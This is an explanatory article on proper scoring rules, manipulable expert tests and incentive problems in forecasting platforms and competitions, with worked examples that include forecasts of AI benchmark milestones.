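# Scoring rules and rejection tests for expert forecasts when forecasters are strategic

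## What does it mean to test a forecaster who may be bluffing?

The theory of strategic forecasting, which comes mostly from economics and statistics, covers rules for judging probability forecasts when the forecaster may know nothing and may pick numbers to look good. A single forecast shows the difficulty. Suppose someone says there is a 70% chance that an AI system will score above 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, before 2026. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 293 forecasters answered this question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and it resolved No. That result does not refute the 70% forecast, which left a 30% chance of a No. A Yes would not have confirmed the forecast either, because it would also have been consistent with forecasts of 40% or 95%.

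A single outcome still provides a little evidence. If a rival had forecast 40% when the first forecaster said 70%, the rival would have given No a probability of 60%, compared with the first forecaster's 30%, so the result would favour the rival by two to one. An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should then put the probability that the rival had the better forecast at two-thirds.

Testing a forecaster on more forecasts helps, but slowly. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and gave AI systems about an 80% chance of mastering each by the end of the year. One was the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The year before, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Her Olympiad forecast came true,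 as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that several systems got full marks in July. Cotra expected to get four of her five forecasts right. If the correct probability is 80% for every task and the tasks are independent, she would get exactly four right with probability 41%. If the correct probability is 60%, that chance is 26%. So the result she expected would favour 80% over 60% by only about 1.6 to 1. The tasks are also not really independent, since a general jump in capability would help with all of them.

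Elections pose the same problem with even fewer data, and testing the reliability of presidential forecasts may take decades, according to Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. This delay makes bluffing worthwhile, because a forecaster can enjoy a reputation for knowledge for years before the record is long enough to expose him. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, assume that experts want such a reputation whether or not they have earned it. Even a forecaster who knows something can have a reason to misstate it. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, warn that because calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) is hard to check, incentives may shape how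 much uncertainty a forecaster admits to.

### The order of play

A tester asks for a forecast and judges it, and a forecaster supplies it. Many of the papers call them Alice and Bob. The tester first announces the rule by which she will judge. The forecaster reads the rule and commits to a forecast. Then the data arrive, and the rule determines either his payment or whether he passes the test. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) and most of the literature use this sequence.

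Before choosing his forecasts, the forecaster knows exactly what test he has to pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing". In ordinary hypothesis testing, nobody has designed the theory to pass the particular test.

### Scores, tests and contracts

A *score* is a payment whose size depends on the forecast and the outcome. Under one quadratic score, the forecaster receives 1 minus the squared distance between his probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% gets 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. A score is *proper* if the forecaster's expected payment is highest when he reports what he believes.

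A *test* only passes or rejects a forecast. For a single event, the tester might reject a forecast if it gave the actual outcome a probability below 5%. The 70% forecast then passes whether the outcome is Yes or No, and so does a 50% forecast from someone who knows nothing about FrontierMath.

A *contract* attaches payments and penalties to the forecast, and the forecaster may refuse it. In *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), he receives a reward *u* for announcing his forecast and suffers a penalty *d*, larger than *u*, if a test rejects it. If he refuses the contract, he gets zero. The tester can learn from whether he accepts. *Screening* means offering terms that informed people accept and uninformed people turn down, so a tester who managed it would know whether the forecaster was informed before any data came in.

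Contracts are not always practical. Pomatto points out in the lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability* that some forecasts, such as those of a national weather service, have no easily identifiable user who could write one. When a scientific theory is tested, there may be no well-defined decision to base a contract on. In these cases, a test without a contract still creates an incentive, because passing it brings a reputation.

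### A whole law, or one probability at a time

A *law* is a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes, and the true law is the one that generates the data. For example, a law for two days of weather, each rainy or dry, might give a 50% chance of rain on the first day. The chance of rain on the second day might then be 80% if the first day was rainy and 30% if it was dry. Multiplying the probabilities for the two days gives 40% for rain then rain, 10% for rain then dry, 15% for dry then rain and 35% for two dry days.

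A forecaster who announces a full probability distribution over weather sequences at the start commits himself to a forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. If each day has two possible outcomes, this takes three numbers for two days and 1,023 for ten. A forecaster who announces one probability each morning gives only ten numbers over ten days, and he has seen the previous days' weather each time. The tester never learns what he would have said on the second morning if the first day's weather had been different.

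A test is *prequential* if its verdict depends only on the outcomes and on the forecasts along the sequence that occurred. Suppose a second law matches the one above except that it gives rain a 99% chance after a dry first day. If the first day is rainy, a prequential test of the two days must give both laws the same verdict, but a test based on whole laws can give them different verdicts. Olszewski and Sandroni show that when the tester has unlimited data, some tests of whole laws resist bluffing but prequential tests do not.

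### Passing with knowledge and passing without it

An *informed forecaster* knows the true law and reports it, but he does not know the outcomes. Under the two-day law above, he knows that a rainy first day is followed by a dry second day one time in five, but not whether it will happen this time. An *uninformed forecaster* does not know the true law and chooses his report to get paid or to pass the test. Some papers call him a charlatan or a false expert, but he need not be stupid, and he knows the rule. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) uses a weaker sense of "informed": its expert starts with only a belief about which law is true, and his advantage is that he can gather evidence before he reports.

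A sensible test should rarely reject an informed forecaster. A test *accepts the truth* with probability 1 − ε if, whatever the true law, a forecaster who reports it passes with at least that probability. Rejecting such a forecaster is a *type I error*. Formally, for each law *P*, the tester chooses a set *A* of sequences on which a forecaster who reports *P* passes, with *P*(*A*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The tester must decide which improbable events count against which law. If rain is a fair coin toss, every sequence of ten days has probability 1/1,024, so a tester who rejected a law whenever something improbable happened would reject the fair coin every time. Suppose instead that a law gives rain a 70% chance on each of 100 days, independently. She could pass it if between 60 and 80 of the days are rainy, which has a probability of about 98% under that law.

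This is also a *finite test*, meaning that each forecast passes or fails after a number of observations known in advance. A rule that passes the forecaster if the share of rainy days approaches 70% in the long run is not a finite test, because no finite number of days determines the long-run share.

The uninformed forecaster's main strategy is to choose his report at random. Before the data arrive, he draws a law from a lottery he designs. A crude example is a coin toss between "rain every day" and "dry every day". The tester sees only the law he reports, so she cannot tell whether he knew it or picked it at random.

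A test is *manipulable* if the forecaster can choose his forecast by a lottery that gives him a high probability of passing on every possible sequence of data. That probability comes from the lottery, so he doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Pomatto gives a simple example. The tester fixes a benchmark law, say the fair coin, and passes the forecaster if his law gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over three days there are eight possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1/8. The forecaster picks one at random and announces the law that gives it zero and each of the others 1/7. Since 1/7 is more than 1/8, he passes unless the weather follows the sequence he excluded. His chance of passing is 7/8 whatever happens, and over ten days it rises to 1,023/1,024. An informed forecaster can do far worse on the same test, because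 if the true law is the fair coin and he reports it, he ties with the benchmark and is certain to fail.

Even with that defect repaired, any finite test that accepts the truth under every law is manipulable. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) attributes this to the tester's ignorance combined with her limited data.

A tester can do better if she knows more about the process being forecast. Suppose she knows that rain comes independently each day with a chance of either 90% or 10%, and she rejects any other report at once. After three days, she passes a forecaster who reported 90% if at least two days were rainy, and one who reported 10% if at least two were dry. An informed forecaster passes with probability 97.2%. An uninformed one can pass half the time by tossing a fair coin to choose his report. No other way of randomizing guarantees him more, because favoring one report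 lowers his chance of passing if the other is correct. Olszewski and Sandroni use a similar case with two possible laws to show that manipulation is not inevitable.

A strategic forecaster's chance of passing depends heavily on whether he or the tester moves first. With two days, there are four possible sequences of outcomes. Among the tests that accept the true law with probability at least 3/8 is one that singles out a sequence and fails a law only if that sequence occurs and the law gave it a probability below 5/8. The tester can build such a test around any of the four sequences. No law can give 5/8 to two different sequences, so for any lottery the forecaster uses to pick a law, there is at least one sequence to which the chosen law gives 5/8 or more with probability no more than 1/4. A tester who could foresee the lottery would single out that sequence, and the forecaster would have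 at most a 1/4 chance of passing if it occurred. A forecaster who reads the test first can guarantee himself very nearly a 3/8 chance of passing against any test in the class, whichever sequence occurs.

### Prior belief or worst case

Suppose the test with the 90% and 10% laws comes with a contract that pays the forecaster 1 for taking part and fines him 3 if he is rejected. An informed forecaster has a 2.8% risk of rejection, so he expects to net about 0.92 and accepts. Whether an uninformed forecaster accepts depends on how he makes decisions when he does not know the odds.

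A *worst-case* (or maxmin) forecaster judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over the laws he thinks possible. His best lottery is the even coin toss, which gives him a 50% chance of rejection under either law and an expected payoff of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Refusing the test gives him zero, so he refuses. Pomatto applies the same reasoning to tests without money, where the gain is recognition, the loss is public discredit, and declining gives zero.

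A forecaster with a *prior belief* assigns probabilities to the laws and averages over them. Suppose he thinks the rainy law is 80% likely to be true. If he announces that law, he expects about a 78% chance of passing and values the contract at about 0.35, so he accepts even though he does not know which law is true. He would refuse only if his belief in the rainy law were between about 32% and 68%.

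Whitmeyer and Zhang use the minimax theorem to link the two assumptions. They show that the highest payoff a forecaster can guarantee by randomising equals his payoff under the prior that makes acceptance least attractive. In the rain example, that prior is fifty-fifty and also gives −0.5. So if a worst-case forecaster refuses a contract, a forecaster would also refuse it under at least one prior, but may welcome it under many others.

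The worst-case assumption makes negative results stronger and positive results weaker. If a bluffer who assumes the worst accepts a contract, every less pessimistic bluffer will accept it too, so the tester learns nothing from the acceptance. If she declines, the contract is only shown to deter the most cautious bluffers, and people who put themselves forward as experts are probably not the most cautious. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that an uninformed expert who is less pessimistic about his prospects may still accept the contract in their test.

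## Does a proper scoring rule keep uninformed forecasters out?

The quadratic score in the FrontierMath example is a version of the score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For a yes/no event, the *Brier score* is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The payments in the earlier example were 1 minus this score.

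Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability *q* and reports *p*. He expects a Brier score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

Multiplying this out gives *q* − 2*qp* + *p*², which equals

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term depends only on his belief, so he cannot change it. The second is zero if he reports *q* and positive if he reports anything else, so he minimizes his expected score by reporting *q*. If he believes 70%, he expects a score of 0.21 if he reports 70% and 0.25 if he reports 90%.

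Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

In 1952, I. J. Good proposed another proper rule, which pays the forecaster the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he believes the probability of an event is *q* and reports *p*, his expected payment is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* = *q*. The logarithmic rule penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier rule does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% would owe an infinite amount, which no tester could collect.

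For events with more than two outcomes, Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, give a general formula. They add up the squared errors over all the outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes/no event, and reverse the sign so that higher is better. Let *f* be the forecaster's belief and *g* his report, each a list of probabilities. His expected score is

‖*f*‖² − ‖*f* − *g*‖² − 1,

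where ‖*f*‖² is the sum of the squares of the probabilities in *f*, and ‖*f* − *g*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between belief and report. To derive this, note that the score after outcome *s* is 2*g*(*s*) − ‖*g*‖² − 1. Averaging over the outcomes with the weights in *f* gives 2*f*·*g* − ‖*g*‖² − 1, where *f*·*g* multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results. Completing the square gives the formula. For example, a forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 50% chance of being dry, 30% of rain and 20% of snow expects −0.62 if he is honest. If he reports 70%, 20% and 10% instead, he expects −0.68. The difference of 0.06 is the squared distance between the two lists.

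*Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (Savage, 1971) and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) show that under a proper rule, the payment a forecaster expects from an honest report is a convex function of his belief, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. If he receives 1 minus his Brier score, he expects 1 when he is certain that the event will or won't happen, and 0.75 when he gives it a 50% chance.

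Reporting 70% amounts to choosing the straight line that touches this curve at 70%, called the tangent. The line's height at the right-hand end, 0.91, is his payment if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end, 0.51, is his payment if it does not. His expected payment is the line's height at his true belief. A convex curve never goes below its tangents, so the best line for him is the one that touches the curve at his true belief. Any convex curve produces a proper rule this way, and every proper rule comes from such a curve.

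### Paying people who know nothing

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster an incentive to report what he believes, whether or not he has good reason to believe it. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who is paid one minus his score receives 0.75 even if he knows nothing about the event.

The tester could charge an entry fee to keep such people out. But an expert who knows that the true probability is 50% also expects 0.75, so any fee low enough to attract him guarantees a profit to someone who has never thought about the question. A fee of 0.80 would deter every expert who knows that the true probability is between about 28% and 72%, including one who knows it is 70% and so expects only 0.79. It would still not keep out an ignorant person who feels 90% sure, because he expects 0.91.

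Other proper rules have the same problem. At the lowest point of the convex curve, the tangent line is flat, so the report there pays the same amount whatever happens. If the lowest point is at one end of the curve, the report there pays at least that amount. No informed forecaster expects less than this amount, so terms that attract all informed forecasters give an uninformed one a safe way to profit. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, prove a similar result for contracts in general, including those with penalties.

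The argument assumes that the tester wants to attract informed forecasters whatever the true probability is. If she already knows that the chance of rain is either 90% or 10%, she can charge a fee of 0.80 to keep out worst-case forecasters who don't know which chance is correct. They can guarantee themselves only 0.75, while informed forecasters expect 0.91 and pay the fee.

A long record of scores may not identify informed forecasters, because a forecaster's average depends on which questions he answers. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that an honest forecaster who knows the true probability *q* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). To keep an average of 0.09 from getting worse, he should therefore avoid every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if he knows that probability exactly. An expert who answers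 hard questions can end up with a worse average than a novice who answers only easy ones.

Platforms can correct for question difficulty by subtracting the average score of the other forecasters. This keeps the rule proper, since nobody controls the others' scores, but it lets people who know nothing gain by copying. Suppose two forecasters say 60% and 80%, and a newcomer copies their average of 70%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.10 and his is 0.09. If it does not, theirs average 0.50 and his is 0.49. He beats their average by 0.01 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast can never do worse than the others' average score. Where a platform adds up these relative scores, a forecaster with no knowledge therefore gains by copying instead of leaving a question blank. One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought in 2021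 that copying the community median could bring a new user into the top 100 there within a few months.

A proper rule can still give an uninformed forecaster a reason to learn. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) studies a forecaster who can buy coin flips at a fixed cost before making a prediction. Suppose he has to forecast a coin's next flip and considers every possible bias equally likely. With no information, he says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. Seeing one flip would lower this to 0.222, two flips to 0.208 and three to 0.200. If each flip costs him 0.012, he buys two and stops. The paper also derives an index that ranks proper rules by how much error they leave when information is cheap, which gives a tester who wants forecasters to do research a reason to prefer some proper rules over others.

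### What propriety requires

The proof that a proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score. He does if his payment rises in proportion to his score and he is *risk-neutral*, meaning that he values a gamble at its average payoff. Prizes for the top few and pass marks make payment no longer proportional to score, so a dishonest report can be worthwhile.

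Risk aversion also distorts reports. Suppose a forecaster gets 1 minus his Brier score in money, but his satisfaction grows only with the square root of the amount. If he believes 70%, he does best to report about 65%, because moving towards 50% makes his payment less uncertain. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs by Paying in Chance*, discuss the remedy of paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. A 70% forecast could earn a 91% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 51% chance if it does not. A forecaster who wants the prize then reports honestly, however much he dislikes risk, because that gives him the best overall chance of winning.

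The forecaster must also have nothing else to gain from his report. Under the Brier rule, a misreport lowers his expected score by only the square of its size, so a small distortion makes little difference to the score. If an analyst's clients like high forecasts and pay him an extra 0.2 times the probability he announces, he does best to report 10 percentage points more than he believes. This lowers his expected score by 0.01 and earns him 0.02 from the clients. Sempere and Lawsen note that the prestige of a high rank can have a similar effect, especially as forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise.

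A stake in the outcome does not change what a risk-neutral forecaster should report if he has no influence over the event. If he can influence it, the scoring rule may give him a reason to interfere. For example, a forecaster who reports 70% earns 0.40 more if the event happens than if it does not.

For honest reporting to be his best choice, a forecaster also has to care equally about payments after a Yes and after a No. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security, who was asked whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. A Yes could earn him many points soon, but he would probably have to wait five years for points from a No, and he expected not to care about his score by then. If he thought both answers equally likely but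 gave points from a No half the weight, the Brier rule would lead him to report a 67% chance of Yes. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers instead of the event itself.

### A platform rule that was not proper

Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was using an improper scoring rule in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed and the score covered only the time up to then, but it counted as much as one from a question that ran its full length.

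In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark. Otherwise it never happens, and the question closes after a year. A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other fifty. If the event happens, his whole score comes from the first two weeks. If it does not, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of his score, and the rest is perfect. He therefore expects

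0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*².

The expected score, where lower is better, is lowest when the forecaster reports a *p* of about 74%, although the true probability is 10%. That report has an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest one. A forecaster who knows nothing at first, says 50% and then drops to zero has an expected score of 0.034, so he will also tend to outrank an honest expert. This matters because Good Judgment picked its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users.

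To make the rule proper, Sempere and Lawsen recommend weighting the score by the share of the planned period that has passed when the question closes. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10%. Questions that close early are worth fewer points. Metaculus already scored its questions this way, and its new users often found it confusing.

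There is little evidence that the flaw changed real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's probabilities seemed too high at the start. They doubt that anyone was consciously exploiting the rule, and the probabilities on a single question could have been too high for other reasons. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, during the agency's forecasting tournament, but other participants had voted not to correct it. The company's separate platform for Superforecasters used a proper rule.

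The flaw may also have affected a finding from that tournament. The winning team improved its scores by *extremizing*, or moving the crowd's average closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the improper rule can reward this even when the original probability is correct. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's scheduled period and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% instead of 60% in the first half improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150 (lower is better). They guess that the effect on the tournament's results was small.

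### Making uninformed reports harmless

Since a proper rule cannot keep uninformed forecasters out, the tester might settle for preventing them from misleading her. *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) proposes a contract under which informed experts report honestly and uninformed ones repeat what the tester already believed, so their reports leave her view unchanged.

Joshua Teitelbaum explained the contract with an example in a 2014 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A company, Alcoa, wants to know whether the US tax authority will disallow a deduction. It has its own estimate and hires an expert. Alcoa pays him a fixed fee plus the Brier score of its estimate minus the Brier score of his report, so he earns more than the fee if he does better than Alcoa and less if he does worse.

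Suppose Alcoa's estimate is 30%. By the formula at the start of this section, if the true probability is *q* and the expert reports *p*, the variable part of his fee has an expected value of

(0.3 − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

An expert who knows that *q* is 80% does best to report 80%, and expects to earn 0.25 on top of the fixed fee. An uninformed worst-case expert judges each report by the lowest expected payoff it could bring. If he reports 50%, his expected loss is 0.04 if Alcoa's estimate is correct and 0.16 if the true probability is zero. Any report other than 30% could bring an expected loss, and so could choosing a report at random, which also loses on average if Alcoa is right. He therefore repeats Alcoa's 30% and collects the fixed fee.

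Alcoa can adopt whatever the expert reports without knowing which kind of expert it has hired. Sandroni (2012) claimed, in an abstract for an earlier version, that the decision maker does as well as if there were no incentive problem between her and the expert. The result needs only one outcome to judge the forecast by, and Sandroni shows that it holds even if the tester does not know the expert's attitude to risk. It also covers any finite number of outcomes and any proper scoring rule. But Alcoa still pays the fixed fee to an uninformed expert who tells it nothing new, and it cannot tell from a report of 30% whether the expert is uninformed or knows that 30% is correct.

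The tester must have a probability for every outcome before she writes the contract. For a forecast of which of the next ten days will be rainy or dry, she needs the same 1,023 numbers that a forecaster would have to supply. The contract also doesn't improve a bad starting estimate, since the uninformed expert reports it back to her.

The result depends heavily on the worst-case assumption, which Teitelbaum compares to extreme risk aversion. He still finds it reasonable for someone who has to announce a probability in complete ignorance. But many uninformed people do not feel ignorant. Suppose the true probability is 30%, as Alcoa thinks, but the expert is wrongly convinced it is 80%. He reports 80% and expects to gain 0.25, but his true expected payoff is a loss of 0.25. Alcoa pays him less on average, but it has replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Worst-case caution doesn't solve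 this if the expert wrongly rules out the truth. If he is certain that the probability is between 60% and 90%, his most cautious report is 60%, which is twice the true figure.

In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya (2007) define harm by its effect on the tester's decisions. The tester starts with a theory of how events will unfold and makes choices based on it. Echenique and Shmaya construct a test that is guaranteed to pass a true theory and passes a false one only if adopting it in place of her original theory would do no substantial harm. For example, suppose a farmer should plant if the chance of rain is above 40%, and she initially puts it at 60%. A false forecast of 80% would do no harm because she would plant anyway, but a false forecast of 30% would stop her from planting, and she could lose the harvest.

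This test can still pass a forecaster who knows nothing, and the tester must have an initial theory and a definite use for the forecast. Different users may disagree about which theories to accept because they start from different beliefs. Echenique and Shmaya find that a society of such cautious decision makers can collectively reject most theories, including true ones, although some versions of the test lead the society to accept true theories and reject false ones.

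## Why does a prize or a pass mark change what forecasters report?

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who want the highest expected score, but many forecasters want only to score well enough to qualify, or to beat everyone else. Scoring higher than that gains them nothing, so they may accept a slightly lower expected score in return for a better chance of qualifying or winning.

### A pass mark

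Suppose a tester asks for forecasts of ten independent events and passes anyone whose mean squared error (the average Brier score) is at most 0.215. The forecaster knows that each event has a 60% chance of happening. If he reports 60% for all ten, each event that happens adds 0.16 to his total error and each one that does not adds 0.36. He needs at least eight events to happen to pass, because seven give him an average of 0.220 and eight give him 0.200. The probability of eight or more is about 17%.

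If he reports 70% instead, the two amounts become 0.09 and 0.49. His average error is now 0.210 if seven events occur, so he passes with seven or more, and the probability of that is about 38%. His expected error rises from 0.24 to 0.25, so he would lose a little if the tester paid him by his score. With a pass mark, the same misreport more than doubles his chance of success. Even an honest expert expects an error above the mark, so he passes only if more events occur than he expects, and exaggerating reduces the number he needs.

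The pass mark also hides what the forecaster believes. If he gives the same probability for all ten events, any probability between about 63% and 77% passes when seven or more events happen, and none passes when exactly six happen. A forecaster who believes each event has a 55% chance and one who believes each has a 95% chance therefore both do best to say 70%. The tester learns only that they think the events are more likely than not. Someone who knows nothing and says 70% on a hunch passes just as often as an expert who games the rule, and more than twice as often as an honest expert.

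A lenient pass mark distorts reports in the other direction. If the tester raises the mark to 0.25, an honest report of 60% passes only if six or more events happen, which has a probability of about 63%. A report of 50% always passes, because its error is exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

### Competing for a single prize

In a contest with one prize, the rivals' scores act as the pass mark. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the one who says 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he instead reports anything above 90%, he wins whenever the event happens, which he thinks has an 80% chance.

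Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% loses only about 0.012 of expected score by saying 91%, and he raises his chance of beating the other forecaster from 20% to 80%. If he earns 1 minus his Brier score, a bonus of 0.03 for coming first is enough to make exaggerating worthwhile.

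Contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on the American college basketball tournament run by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sometimes a forecaster does best by changing his estimate only slightly, rather than moving it to an extreme. Witkowski and colleagues also consider three forecasters estimating a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the honest average of 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one instead reports just under 0.5, he is closest whenever the number falls below his estimate, so he wins almost half the time.

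A decision maker who knows that forecasters are competing can partly correct their reported probabilities, and Lichtendahl and Winkler show how. Exaggeration can even be useful. Lichtendahl and other colleagues showed in 2013 that, in one common model of public and private information, it makes the simple average of the forecasts more accurate than honest reporting would. Witkowski and colleagues reply that some ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and that these can make use of honest reports.

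### Awarding the prize by lottery

A contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, cannot always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. If there is one yes/no event and the rivals' reports are fixed, a report wins always, never, only after a Yes, or only after a No. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must win after exactly the same outcomes. A forecaster who believes one of these probabilities has the same chance of winning if they report another. The same argument holds for any finite number of events, because there are still only finitely many sets of outcomes after which a report can win.

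Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a lottery in which better forecasts get better odds. They call it Event Lotteries Forecasting, or ELF. For one event with *n* forecasters, it works as follows:

1. The organiser gives each forecaster a score between 0 and 1 under a proper rule, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
2. She subtracts the average score of the other forecasters from his.
3. She divides the difference by *n* and adds it to 1/*n*. The result is his chance of winning.
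4. She draws the winner with these chances, which always add up to 1.

If the two forecasters who believe 80% and 90% both report honestly and the event happens, their scores are 0.96 and 0.99, and the first forecaster has a 48.5% chance of the prize. If the event does not happen, their scores are 0.36 and 0.19, and his chance is 58.5%. Because he believes the event is 80% likely, he puts his overall chance of the prize at 50.5%. If he reports 95% instead, this falls to about 49.4%.

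Subtracting the others' average keeps the rule proper, as it does when platforms score forecasters against one another. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had already used this subtraction for payments between forecasters. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also make the chances add up to 1, but that sum can differ between a Yes and a No, which would give forecasters a reason to shift their reports towards the less likely outcome. As with payment in chances of a fixed prize, the forecaster's attitude to risk does not matter.

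ELF makes honest reporting the best strategy, but the most accurate forecaster can still lose. That forecaster always has the best odds of winning, but the odds never exceed 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of entrants, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance in a contest with 100 entrants. A newcomer who can see the other forecasts and copies their average has at least a 1/*n* chance, for the same reason that copying worked on forecasting platforms. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for one event and two forecasters, no honest contest is better than ELF at picking the more accurate one. Their proof covers contests that treat the forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favour the more accurate.

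With many independent events, the better forecaster is much more likely to win if the organizer holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Suppose each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, and an expert knows which, while his only rival says 50% every time. The expert's expected score on each event is 0.91 against the rival's 0.75, so he wins each lottery with probability 58%. A single ELF lottery over all the events would also give him a 58% chance of the prize, however many events there were. With 100 separate lotteries, his chance is about 95%, and it approaches certainty as events are added.

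The guarantee of honesty now also requires that learning about one event not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI milestones would probably not meet this condition because they often share causes. The events must also differ for any contest to pick the best forecaster reliably, because a thousand copies of one event would provide no more information than a single copy.

### Do long contests make forecasters honest?

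Most organisers still give the prize to the forecaster with the best total score. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) call this rule *Simple Max* in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. They test a common belief that its incentive problems fade as the number of events grows.

A prize distorts forecasts severely when there is only one event. Suppose one forecaster knows that the event has a 30% chance, while the other knows only that the chance is either 30% or 70%, with both equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only his own strategy, the informed forecaster reports 0% instead of 30%, and the uninformed one tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% instead of reporting 50%. The uninformed forecaster then wins 40% of the time.

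With many events, the best forecaster has a different reason to misreport, because he can give up some of his expected lead to make winning more likely. Suppose the earlier expert, who knows the 90% and 10% chances, has a rival who always says 50%. If the expert reports honestly over ten events, he wins outright with up to two surprises (events that go against the odds) and ties with three. His chance of the prize is about 96% if a tie counts as half a win. If he moves halfway to his rival, saying 70% and 30%, he wins with up to three surprises and ties with four, which raises his chance to about 99%. His expected score is worse than if he were honest, but still well ahead of his rival's.

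Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging persists in contests however many events they include. In their setting, one forecaster knows the chances and the others know nothing. If everyone were reporting nearly honestly, the informed forecaster would do better by moving their reports halfway towards 50%, so nearly honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

The gain from hedging can become tiny, though. Over 100 events, the honest expert would lose to his 50% rival less than once in a million contests. A forecaster who cared only about winning would still hedge, but one who also valued honesty or his score even slightly might not.

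Monroe and colleagues also find conditions that keep two competing forecasters approximately honest. Each must be uncertain about the events and the other's reports, and neither can expect to be far ahead or behind. In a close contest with many events, a slightly better score on one event raises the chance of winning roughly in proportion. Maximising the chance of winning is therefore almost the same as maximising the expected score, which forecasters do by reporting honestly if the scoring rule is proper. The bound on the size of any misreport shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many events.

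These conditions become harder to meet as a contest gets longer, because a small difference in skill eventually produces a clear leader. The proof covers only two forecasters. In a larger field, a contestant has to beat the best of his rivals, and Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know when they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that Simple Max still usually picks one of the best forecasters when there are enough events. If so, exaggeration matters less to an organiser who only wants to find talent than to one who wants to use the forecasts.

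### Betting every answer on one scenario

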